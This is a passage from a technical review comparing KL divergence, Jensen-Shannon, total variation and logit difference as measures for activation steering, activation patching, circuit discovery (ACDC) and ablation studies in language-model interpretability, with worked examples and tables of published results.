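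Dual steering uses the same matrix, F. Each small step goes in the direction F⁻¹β, apart from a correction for near-certain predictions. Of all small steps that raise the probe score by a given amount, a step in this direction has the lowest KL divergence.

For larger steps, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the KL. If two tokens are equally likely and steering raises one logit by 10, the formula gives 12.5 nats, but the actual KL is 0.69. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and steering raises its logit by 5, the formula gives 0.012 nats, but the actual KL is 0.51. The underestimate is more worrying for safety, because the predicted KL is tiny even though the token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.13.

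### Steering with a Fisher penalty

The method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), searches for a good answer to one prompt at a time. It uses a separate vector for each position in the answer, starting at zero. In each round, the model writes a group of answers and a reward function scores them. MISVO then updates the vectors to make high-scoring answers more likely, while applying a penalty whose gradient is Fu. After the last round, it returns the best answer from any round.

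Entesari and colleagues estimate F only once, from the unsteered answers in the first round, to save computation. The penalty also ignores how changing one token affects the contexts of later ones. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a fixed answer length, the combined error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the steering size. The bound is looser for longer answers and larger vocabularies, and it doesn't guarantee a small KL after a long search.

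They tested four models on questions from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and three on programming problems. They compared MISVO with best-of-N and Adaptive Importance Sampling on Pre-logits (AISP), which also searches for steering vectors, using the same number of sampled answers for each method. MISVO had the highest average reward in five of the seven settings, tied with best-of-N in one, and scored below AISP in one.

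The table gives a closer comparison on 100 preference questions with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. KL is in nats per answer.

| Method | Reward | KL | Length of steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 | 340 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 | 475 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 | 459 |
| Penalty on squared vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 | 48 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 | 2,632 |
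| Best of 256 answers | 8.89 | – | – |

MISVO's KL of 47.5 nats is less than a third of the KL without a penalty, and its reward is no lower. But that KL is still large. Answers have at most 512 tokens, so it averages at least 0.09 nats per token. The search therefore ends well outside the range where the theory gives useful guarantees.

The KL in the table is the reverse KL at each token, computed on text generated by the unsteered model, so it is not the KL between the steered and unsteered models' distributions over whole answers.

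The direct KL penalty did worse than the approximation on both reward and KL, possibly because the full KL gradient includes the noisy effect on later tokens. In a separate test with 500 questions and one random seed, reward was 9.26 with the fixed Fisher matrix, 9.06 with the matrix averaged over steered text instead, 8.92 with the matrix also recalculated for the steered probabilities, and 8.35 with the KL penalty. Closer approximations to KL did no better, so MISVO's advantage probably comes from an easier search and not from an accurate estimate of the side effects.

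The comparison with the length penalty is less informative. All the penalties had a weight of 1, which kept the length-penalized vectors so short that the model barely changed. A weaker length penalty might have done much better. Entesari and colleagues also used the same reward model to search for answers and to score them, so we can't tell from the rewards whether any method exploited that model's errors.

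### A KL cut-off for failed interventions

KL can also serve as a warning that steering has broken the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried this on Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. An attribution graph maps how a model's internal features influence one another and the answer. The paper's method groups features that seem to represent the same concept, such as "Texas", and then tests the groups by steering.

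A typical test prompts the model for the capital of the state containing a certain city. The program suppresses the features for that state and amplifies those for another. The swap succeeds if the model names the other state's capital. With the best combination of groups and a tuned strength, 72.8% of 2,450 swaps between US states succeeded, compared with 0.7% for randomly chosen features.

Birardi and Paulo examined the forward KL from the unsteered to the steered distribution in 30 runs. All 11 runs with a KL of 12 nats or more failed, but only 7 of the 19 runs below that cut-off succeeded.

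Three of those 12 failures were scoring errors: the model gave a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "St. Paul" for "Saint Paul". Counting them as successes raises the share from 37% to 53%. In three others, steering led the model to the wrong answer within the right concept. Because such errors are possible, a cut-off on total KL can't confirm success. The original answer should lose probability in any successful swap, which raises KL, but KL does not depend on whether the replacement is correct.

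At a forward KL of 12 nats, tokens the unsteered model would produce are, on a geometric average, about 160,000 times less likely under steering. JS and TV are probably close to their maximum for changes this large, so they would separate these runs much less clearly than forward KL does.

The cut-off of 12 is uncertain because Birardi and Paulo chose it from the same 30 runs. Rejecting 11 runs at random would have had about a 2.5% chance of keeping all 7 successes. That is some evidence that KL carries information, but the runs probably include the same pairs of states at several strengths, which weakens the evidence. Testing the cut-off on new prompts and another model would show whether it generalizes.

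They also used KL to choose the steering strength. For most of the ten pairs they examined, KL rose roughly in a straight line between strengths of 5 and 20. For a swap from Kansas to Oklahoma, the line reaches 12 nats at a strength of 11.7, and the procedure would then retry the swap at a strength of 9, about 80% of 11.7.

A larger search first tried a fixed list of steering strengths and then used KL to decide where to look between them. The fixed list produced 93% of the successes that the search added, so KL contributed little.

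### KL compared with stability and collateral change

Comparing output probabilities can also miss side effects inside the model. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured changes both in output probabilities and inside the model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that researchers can use as a steering vector.

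Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and used two main scores. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the logit change in each context and the average logit change. It is 1 if steering always pushes the logits along the same line. Collateral change is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the length of the logit change. Duan also used forward KL as an additional score, with and without dividing it by this length.

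Duan's main question is whether side effects can be predicted before steering. Duan trained a simple model on statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, then used it to pick features predicted to be clean (stable, with little collateral change) or messy. The table shows p-values for the difference between these groups in new contexts. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

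| Model | Stability | Collateral change | KL | KL divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.000004 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.00000001 | 0.62 | 0.066 | 0.00003 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

In GPT-2-small, all four scores separated the groups. In Pythia-70M, stability separated them clearly but raw KL did not. In Gemma-2-2B, the predicted-clean features had slightly less collateral change (0.433 compared with 0.450), but neither KL score showed a difference. A study that reported only KL would have missed this difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted-clean features also had less collateral change (0.209 compared with 0.281) but were not significantly more stable.

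The Gemma result does not prove that KL missed something harmful. A later feature can change without affecting the next token, perhaps because other changes cancel it out. The change might still affect tokens further on, which KL at one position does not measure. The logit change also differed slightly in size between the two Gemma groups, which may explain part of the small gap in collateral change.

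Dividing KL by the length of the logit change has its own problems. By the small-step formula, KL grows with the square of the strength and the length grows only in proportion to it, so their ratio doubles when the strength doubles. Dividing KL by the squared length instead would remove this dependence for small steps. The length also gives every token equal weight, however unlikely the token is. In Pythia-70M, the logit changes were longer in the predicted-clean group (37.6 compared with 32.9), so part of the difference in the last column may come from the division.

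Collateral change also depends on steering strength. In GPT-2-small, the clean group kept its advantage in stability at half and double the original strength, but its advantage in collateral change was no longer significant at double strength. Results at one strength therefore may not hold at another, even with the same scoring method.

### Optimal transport between activations

Some steering methods use a Wasserstein distance between activations rather than between outputs. Entesari and colleagues mention a recent one that uses optimal transport to adapt steering to each input. Such methods generally collect activations from texts with and without the desired property, then look for the way to move one group onto the other with the least total movement, usually measured by the squared distance each activation travels.

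If the two groups have the same shape and differ only in position, the optimal transport plan adds the difference between their averages, which is the ordinary steering vector, to every activation. If the groups differ in spread or form several clusters, different activations need different shifts, which transport can provide but a single vector cannot.

The transport cost does not measure side effects on the output. At the last layer, two shifts of equal length have equal transport cost, yet one may raise every logit equally, leaving the output probabilities unchanged, while the other reverses the model's answer. Anyone evaluating these methods therefore still needs to compare outputs with and without steering, ideally where the steering is not meant to have an effect.

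## KL divergence against logit difference in activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a language model produce a given answer. They can score the change in the output with a KL divergence, as in the steering studies, but many prefer the logit difference, which is simpler. The choice of score can change which components they identify.

### A task with two names

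A much-studied task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does this well. It consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Researchers call such a set of components, together with the connections between them, a circuit.

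To test one head, a researcher also needs a corrupted prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher then runs the model three times:

1. on the clean prompt, saving the internal signals
2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the output
3. on the corrupted prompt again, with the head's signal replaced by the one saved from the clean run

If the third run restores "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run and checking whether the output gets worse.

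Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare three scores for the output:

- the probability of the right name
- the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"
- the KL divergence from the clean run's distribution to the patched run's

The logit difference equals ln[P(Mary)/P(John)], so it depends only on how the model divides probability between the two names. The forward KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. With either measure, the effect of a patch is the change in its value. Zhang and Nanda rescale the change in logit difference so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

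### A change that only KL registers

Suppose a researcher disables one of two heads during the clean run. Head A raises the logits of all names equally, and head B distinguishes between the two names. The table gives invented probabilities and scores, assuming the other words keep their relative probabilities.

| | Clean run | Without head A | Without head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
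| John | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| All other words | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Logit difference | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Forward KL from the clean run | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Reverse KL from the clean run | 0 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Removing head A halves the probability of both names, so the logit difference stays the same. Forward KL reflects the 40 percentage points that move to other words, and it ranks head A as more important than head B. That ranking is wrong for studying how the model chooses between the names, but head A does matter for how the model arrives at "Mary" at all, and the logit difference misses this.

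Reverse KL ranks head B first, so even the direction of KL can change the order. Patching studies generally use forward KL.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

The choice of score has affected a well-known claim about factual knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues argued that a model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in".

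Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject by swapping it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to its token embeddings. They then restored the clean activations of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at each token position. To compare positions, they summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token had the larger effect.

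| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corruption swaps the subject, probability strongly supports the claim about the last token, while logit difference gives it very little support. When the corruption adds noise, the two scores rank the positions differently. Switching the score changes the ratio by a factor of 3.5 or 2.3, depending on the corruption, and switching the corruption changes it by a factor of 2.5 or 1.6, depending on the score.

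A likely reason is that probability responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability to only 1.5% if it starts at 0.2%, but to 73% if it starts at 27%. A patch that brings the answer close to the top therefore scores much higher than one that adds the same amount to the logit of an answer that remains unlikely.

The evidence about layers also depends on the corruption method. Meng and colleagues used noise, which produces a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject instead, the peak almost disappeared under both scores. Because the score and the corruption can each change the results this much, the evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last subject token is weaker, though these results don't show that facts are stored somewhere else.

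The GPT-2 XL comparison did not include KL. On the task with two names, Zhang and Nanda compared probability, logit difference and KL, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. With swapped names, logit difference and KL detected both, but probability missed one. In the corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, and detection required a fall of at least 0.027.

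Using either logit difference or KL, patching also detected three of the four heads that signal which name later heads should ignore. With noise, it still detected three using logit difference but only two using KL. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and consider KL reasonable for finding circuits.

### How ACDC removes connections

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose KL for their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). The algorithm starts with the whole model, which for GPT-2 small means about 32,000 connections between components. It works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries removing each incoming connection by replacing the signal along it with the one from a corrupted prompt. If G is the full model's output and H the output with the connections removed so far, ACDC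 removes another connection for good when

KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ

For example, if removing a connection would raise the KL from 0.10 to 0.13 and the threshold τ is 0.0575, ACDC removes it. A lower threshold keeps more connections.

One reason for choosing KL was that it works for any next-token task without a list of right and wrong answers. Conmy and colleagues also found that an algorithm can push a circuit's logit difference well above the full model's. On the names task, the model's logit difference was 4.11, but some circuits reached more than 15. Such a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain. KL can't reward this, because it is lowest when the circuit's output equals the model's.

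One attempt to repair the logit difference was to match the full model's value, but this was unstable, and the value moved between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run. Another was to keep every connection whose removal changed the logit difference much in either direction. This worked even worse on the names task than simply maximizing the logit difference.

### ACDC's comparison of scores

Conmy and colleagues tested how well each score recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. They used the names task and two others. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes a year so that a war ends after it began. In Docstring, a small model picks the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The task score was logit difference for names and Docstring, and a difference in probability for Greater-Than.

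They also tested two older algorithms, Subnetwork Probing (SP) and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP). The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if an algorithm perfectly separates the circuit's connections from all others and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task score | SP, KL | SP, task score | HISP, KL | HISP, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
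| Two names | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

With ACDC, KL did much better than the task score on two tasks and about as well on the third. (The paper's text describes the task score as better on Docstring, which contradicts its reported numbers.) With the other algorithms, the task score did slightly better in five of six cases. KL's large advantage therefore comes from combining it with ACDC's removal rule. HISP ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effects, which may be why it gains nothing from a score that penalizes overshooting.

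The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, because a circuit can closely match one without preserving the model's behaviour. On Docstring, ACDC with KL produced a circuit of 34 connections that closely matched the published one. But its average logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it favoured wrong variable names. The published circuit did too, with an average of −1.6.

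KL divergence helped ACDC only a little in finding the two heads that lower the correct name's logit. ACDC never found them with logit difference, but it did with KL divergence at a threshold of 0.00398. At that threshold it kept 443 connections, including some to heads the original study had not identified.

Rounding errors also matter more at low thresholds. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scored 32,477 connections on the names task by removing them one at a time. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the KL scores were negative or wrong by more than 10%, although the ranking was still correct. In 16-bit arithmetic on GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections belonged in the top 1,000. Computing KL directly from the logits raised this to 99.9%. Researchers should therefore check how their program computed KL before concluding that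 KL selects the wrong components.

### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to compute several scores and to trust logit difference most when the scores conflict. Heimersheim also worked on ACDC, so the two recommendations come from overlapping groups of researchers.

Their first reason is that logit difference lets a researcher choose which two logits to compare, and so exclude components that affect both answers equally, like head A in the example. KL doesn't allow this because it penalizes every departure from the original output. That helps with components that work against the right answer, but it also means KL tracks variation unrelated to the task.

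The second reason is that a model computes its logits by adding up the outputs of its components, apart from a normalization step. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do. But its effect on probability, and on KL, depends on what the logits would be without it.

Logit difference can also be misleading. Suppose the corrupted run gives "John" 0.72 and "Mary" 0.08, so the logit difference is −2.20, and a patch then damages the model so badly that each name has a probability of 0.0001. The logit difference rises to 0. On Zhang and Nanda's scale, where the clean run scores 1, this counts as half the performance restored. KL from the clean run rises from 1.41 to 6.61 nats, correctly showing that the patch is harmful. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and suggest checking each answer's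 logit separately.

Part of the disagreement with ACDC comes from using patching for different purposes. Heimersheim and Nanda mainly discuss exploration, where a person patches one component at a time to work out what it does. ACDC makes thousands of decisions without a person checking them, so a score that it can push too far is more dangerous. For confirming a finished circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda think the choice of score matters less, because all the scores should agree if the circuit is right.

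### Directional KL

KL divergence from the unpatched run rises when a patch moves the output away from that run, whether or not the output gets closer to that of the run supplying the activations. The KL cut-off for failed steering has the same weakness.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, came across this problem while tracing how a steering vector makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing them. They treat the steered run as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted, and patch signals from the first into the second. Their Directional KL is

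KL(P_corrupt‖P_patched) − KL(P_clean‖P_patched)

Suppose the first word can only be "Sure", "Sorry" or "Banana". The corrupted run gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, and the clean run gives "Sorry" 0.90. One patch fully restores the clean output, and another gives "Banana" 0.90. In every case, the other two words get 0.05 each. Plain KL from the corrupted run is 2.46 nats for both patches, while directional KL is 2.46 nats for the first and 0 for the second.

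Directional KL is closer to logit difference than its name suggests. Writing out both divergences and cancelling the terms that don't depend on each token gives

Directional KL = constant + Σ [P_clean(x) − P_corrupt(x)] z(x)

where z(x) is the patched run's logit for token x, and the constant depends only on the clean and corrupted runs. It is a weighted logit difference over the whole vocabulary. If each run is nearly certain of one token, it reduces to the ordinary logit difference between those two tokens, plus the constant. It therefore keeps the linearity that Heimersheim and Nanda value and adds information about other words.

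Cheng and colleagues used Directional KL to check their main results, which rely on logit difference. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, circuits found with the two scores reproduced the steering effect about equally well. The team also tried excluding positions where steering barely changed the output, as measured by the KL between the steered and unsteered runs. A minimum of 1 nat gave marginally better circuits than logit difference. Raising the minimum to 5 nats left only 2,423 of 153,896 positions and gave marginally worse circuits than logit difference.

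This agreement is unsurprising given the formula. Cheng and colleagues also judged the circuits by how much of the logit difference they recovered, which favours circuits found with that score. They didn't report how many connections the circuits shared, and two circuits can perform equally well with different connections. They also didn't test plain KL, so it remains unknown how often its flaw affects real circuits.

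A different comparison, in *Weight Patching* (2026), is somewhat reassuring. Plain KL on the output picked out almost the same heads and neurons as the paper's main score, which measures similarity to a target vector inside the model.

### The score and the ablation method

Researchers testing a circuit must also choose how to switch off the rest of the model. They commonly replace its activations with zeros (zero ablation), their average over many prompts (mean ablation), or activations from another prompt (resampling).

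In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the metric fixed and varied the ablation method. They varied whether they used mean ablation or resampling, whether they removed whole components or single connections, and whether they removed signals at every position or only at those outside the circuit. The names circuit had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, but some combinations gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. Changing the order of averaging also changed the result. The original researchers might have drawn a different circuit if they had started with another combination.

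The ablation method can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny models whose algorithms are known because a program generated their weights. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resampling preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Conmy and colleagues had used resampling to find circuits but judged them against a reference that assumed zero ablation. ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered the circuits in two such models perfectly when Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the search and the reference.

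ACDC's results on language models allow a rough comparison between the choice of score and the choice of ablation, and neither is consistently more important. On the names task, switching from KL to logit difference lowered the area under the curve from 0.869 to 0.589, while switching from resampling to zero ablation lowered it to 0.539. On Greater-Than, the same change of score lowered it from 0.853 to 0.461, and the change of ablation lowered it to 0.701.

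The choice of metric also interacts with the choice of corruption method. If a researcher resamples from other sentences that end just before a name, the model still predicts that a name comes next. Less probability should then move to unrelated words, so KL should include less irrelevant change. Zero ablation can destroy that prediction, which raises KL but has little effect on logit difference. KL and logit difference should therefore agree best when the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only in what the researcher wants to study.

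### Benchmarks with more than one score

Newer benchmarks often report several numbers, but these may all rest on the same score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. One benchmark score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards circuits for doing the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalizes any difference from the full model. If a circuit's logit difference is 20% too large, the first score rises and the second gets worse.

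The second score deals with the overshooting that led Conmy and colleagues to choose KL. But a circuit that leaves out head A can still score perfectly on both, because each depends only on the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of m is perfect. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates circuits in six ways, including their stability when the data change, and reports several ablation methods side by side. Its default score is also logit difference.

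In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each circuit once and scored the same output by KL, logit difference and probability difference. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. KL ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four discovery algorithms produced the circuits. The other two measures also misranked some pairs, so switching from KL to logit difference does not remove the problem.

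Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the check counts only the chosen answer, which can change even when KL is tiny, as in the steering examples. But the losses in accuracy were sometimes large, and the ablation method mattered a lot. In a separate test on altered versions of the published Greater-Than circuit, the less accurate circuit had the better KL score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. The misranked pairs under zero ablation differed in accuracy by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The check always used resampling, which puts zero ablation at a disadvantage.

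Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the altered signals that a circuit receives once the rest of the model is ablated. A circuit can score well because it performs well on those signals, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well. When they restored selected original signals in 100 of the most persistent cases, 96 of the wrong rankings reversed. Because they chose both the cases and the signals, the result shows that ablation can cause such errors, but not how often it does.

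## Averages, worst cases and bounded scores in ablation studies

An ablation study usually tests a component on many prompts and reports the average change in the output. KL has no upper limit, so one badly damaged answer can outweigh many that hardly changed. Jensen-Shannon (JS) cannot exceed about 0.693 and total variation (TV) cannot exceed 1, which limits how much any one prompt can add to the average. Because of these limits, JS and TV also barely distinguish severe damage from total damage.

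### Ten prompts and two components

Suppose a researcher tests a model on ten prompts, first intact, then without component A, then without component B. The intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 on every prompt. Without A, that probability drops to 0.88 on nine prompts and to 0.0001 on the tenth. Without B, it drops to 0.50 on all ten. The table groups all wrong answers into one outcome.

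| | Forward KL | JS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, each of the first nine prompts | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| A, tenth prompt | 7.96 | 0.525 | 0.90 |
| A, mean | 0.80 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| B, every prompt | 0.37 | 0.102 | 0.40 |

A ranks as more important than B by mean KL, but less important by mean JS and mean TV. The tenth prompt accounts for 99.8% of A's total KL.

If removing A left the right answer to the tenth prompt with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, KL on that prompt would fall from 7.96 to 3.82, but JS would fall only from 0.525 to 0.499. At a probability of 0.02, A's mean KL would be 0.32, below B's. The ranking by mean KL therefore depends on whether the right answer keeps a probability of 0.02 or 0.0001, although the model would rarely give that answer in either case.

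JS gives the more useful ranking if a researcher wants to know what the model usually relies on. To rule out rare failures, the researcher has to know about the tenth prompt, which neither average reveals. A mean KL of 0.80 could also come from ten prompts at 0.80 each. Reporting A's median of 0.002 and maximum of 7.96 would distinguish the two cases.

### Known circuits at their worst

The previous section described published circuits for three tasks: choosing between two names, completing a year (Greater-Than) and naming a variable (Docstring). To test how badly these circuits can fail, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) computes the forward KL from the full model to each circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. It replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt.

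One version matched clean and corrupted prompts as in earlier work, so that a pair of names prompts, for example, had the same place and object. The other version allowed any corrupted prompt to be paired with any clean one.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 5.34 | 8.83 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
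| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 7.33 | 9.97 |
| Names | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |

With matched prompts, the names circuit looks fairly faithful on average but fails badly in the worst case. The Docstring circuit's mean and maximum divergence are both higher. Only the Greater-Than circuit remains reliable, with valid top answers even in its ten worst cases.

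The names circuit's failures are too rare to affect its mean KL much, so the mean hides them. The worst 1% of matched pairs contribute only about 4% to 7% of the mean. For component A, by contrast, a single failure determined the mean.

The failures occur on ordinary sentences. In one, Jacob gives someone a necklace after an outing with Stephen. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten worst matched pairs they list involve a basketball.

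The corrupted prompts may also be responsible. In four of those ten pairs, the corrupted prompt happened to contain one of the clean prompt's names, which could have skewed the circuit's output. With unrestricted pairing, seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt. That prompt contained a variable called "file", which the circuit tended to predict even though it did not appear in the clean prompts.

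Unrestricted pairing raised Greater-Than's mean KL from 0.08 to 2.09, well above the maximum KL with matched prompts. Yet in its ten worst cases, where KL exceeded 5, the circuit still gave the same top answer as the full model. A large KL therefore doesn't always mean the top answer has changed.

A maximum also depends on how many prompts a researcher tries, since a longer search may find a larger divergence. A percentile is easier to bound than a maximum. The largest KL among 299 independent prompts has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 99th percentile, but it may be far above that percentile. For a tighter bound, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use the 99.5th percentile of the sample and show that 1,049 prompts give the same confidence.

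### How much damage comes from the replacement

Replacing a component's signal removes information about the prompt, but it can also insert misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the signal with the constant that harms the output least:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over prompts x of L(M_a(x), M(x))

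M(x) is the full model's output, and M_a(x) is the output with the component's signal fixed at a. L measures the difference between them, and the circuit experiments use KL divergence as L. The program starts with a at the component's average signal and improves it by gradient descent.

Zero ablation and mean ablation also use a constant, so they can't cause a lower loss than the best constant. Neither can resampling, because the average loss over random signals is never lower than the loss from the best of them. If three equally likely signals cause losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, resampling gives an average loss of 0.6, while the best constant gives at most 0.2.

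Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the names task. The table shows the result for the median component.

| Standard method | Loss that remains with the best constant | Loss due to the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 67.0% |

The last column depends on what counts as the component's own contribution. Suppose a head sends the same signal on every prompt in the task, indicating that a name comes next. Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the best constant, which here is that same signal, so it gives the head no importance. Zero ablation would show that the model depends on the head, and attributing the resulting loss to the replacement would be misleading.

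Corrupted prompts that changed only the names came much closer to the best constant, whose loss was 88.9% of theirs for the median component. This supports the earlier advice to change only what the researcher wants to study.

The best constant also depends on the divergence. If two candidate constants produced the changes in the first table of this section, minimizing KL would select the one that causes B's moderate damage on every prompt, while minimizing JS would select the one that causes A's severe damage on a single prompt.

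For whole circuits, the choice of replacement can change conclusions about earlier work. The hand-made names circuit looks close to the best possible under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. It looks poor under the other methods, where even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less loss than it did.

Some of the worst-case failures in the previous subsection may also come from resampling. Repeating that test with optimal constants would show how many remain, although a constant chosen to minimize the average loss could still do badly on a rare prompt.

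### KL and accuracy on 75 circuits

Accuracy is another bounded score, because each answer counts only as right or wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and mean KL for 75 circuits, which they extracted from five Pythia models with the ACDC algorithm. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and they varied how common the words were.

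Mean KL ranged from 0.21 to 0.71 across the circuits. In the table, KL comes from the one circuit per model used to choose ACDC's threshold, while accuracy is averaged over 15 circuits, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean KL | Circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.24 | 42% |
| 160 million | 0.28 | 92% |
| 410 million | 0.29 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 93% |
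| 1.4 billion | 0.50 | 88% |

The smallest model has the lowest KL and by far the lowest accuracy. The full model gets only 30% to 67% of answers right, depending on how common the words are, and a faithful circuit reproduces its mistakes. Among the larger models, KL rises from 0.28 to 0.48 between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, but accuracy does not fall.

Even together, the two averages do not show how the damage is spread across prompts. For the largest model, a mean KL of 0.50 could come from a KL of 0.5 nats on every prompt, or from about 4 nats on the 12% of prompts that its circuits get wrong and almost none on the rest.

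Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words. Some connections appeared only in circuits for one frequency range. Adding these connections to a shared core raised accuracy on other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, a difference of about 2 to 3 percentage points. This suggests that the models use mostly the same mechanism for rare and common words.

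They attribute this small advantage to resampling because it disappeared with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. This evidence is weak for the three largest models. Zero ablation cut their accuracy to almost nothing, so the added connections could raise it by no more than 0.4 points, and a score this close to its lower limit can't show a difference of 2 or 3 points. With mean ablation, the advantage in these models was about 5 to 7 points, which is larger than with resampling, though not significant.

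The choice of which connections to keep had a much larger effect. When the team kept only the shared core's own connections, accuracy was between 12% and 62%. When they kept every outgoing connection from the core's components, accuracy rose to between 51% and 99%.

### Jensen-Shannon scores for parts of a prompt

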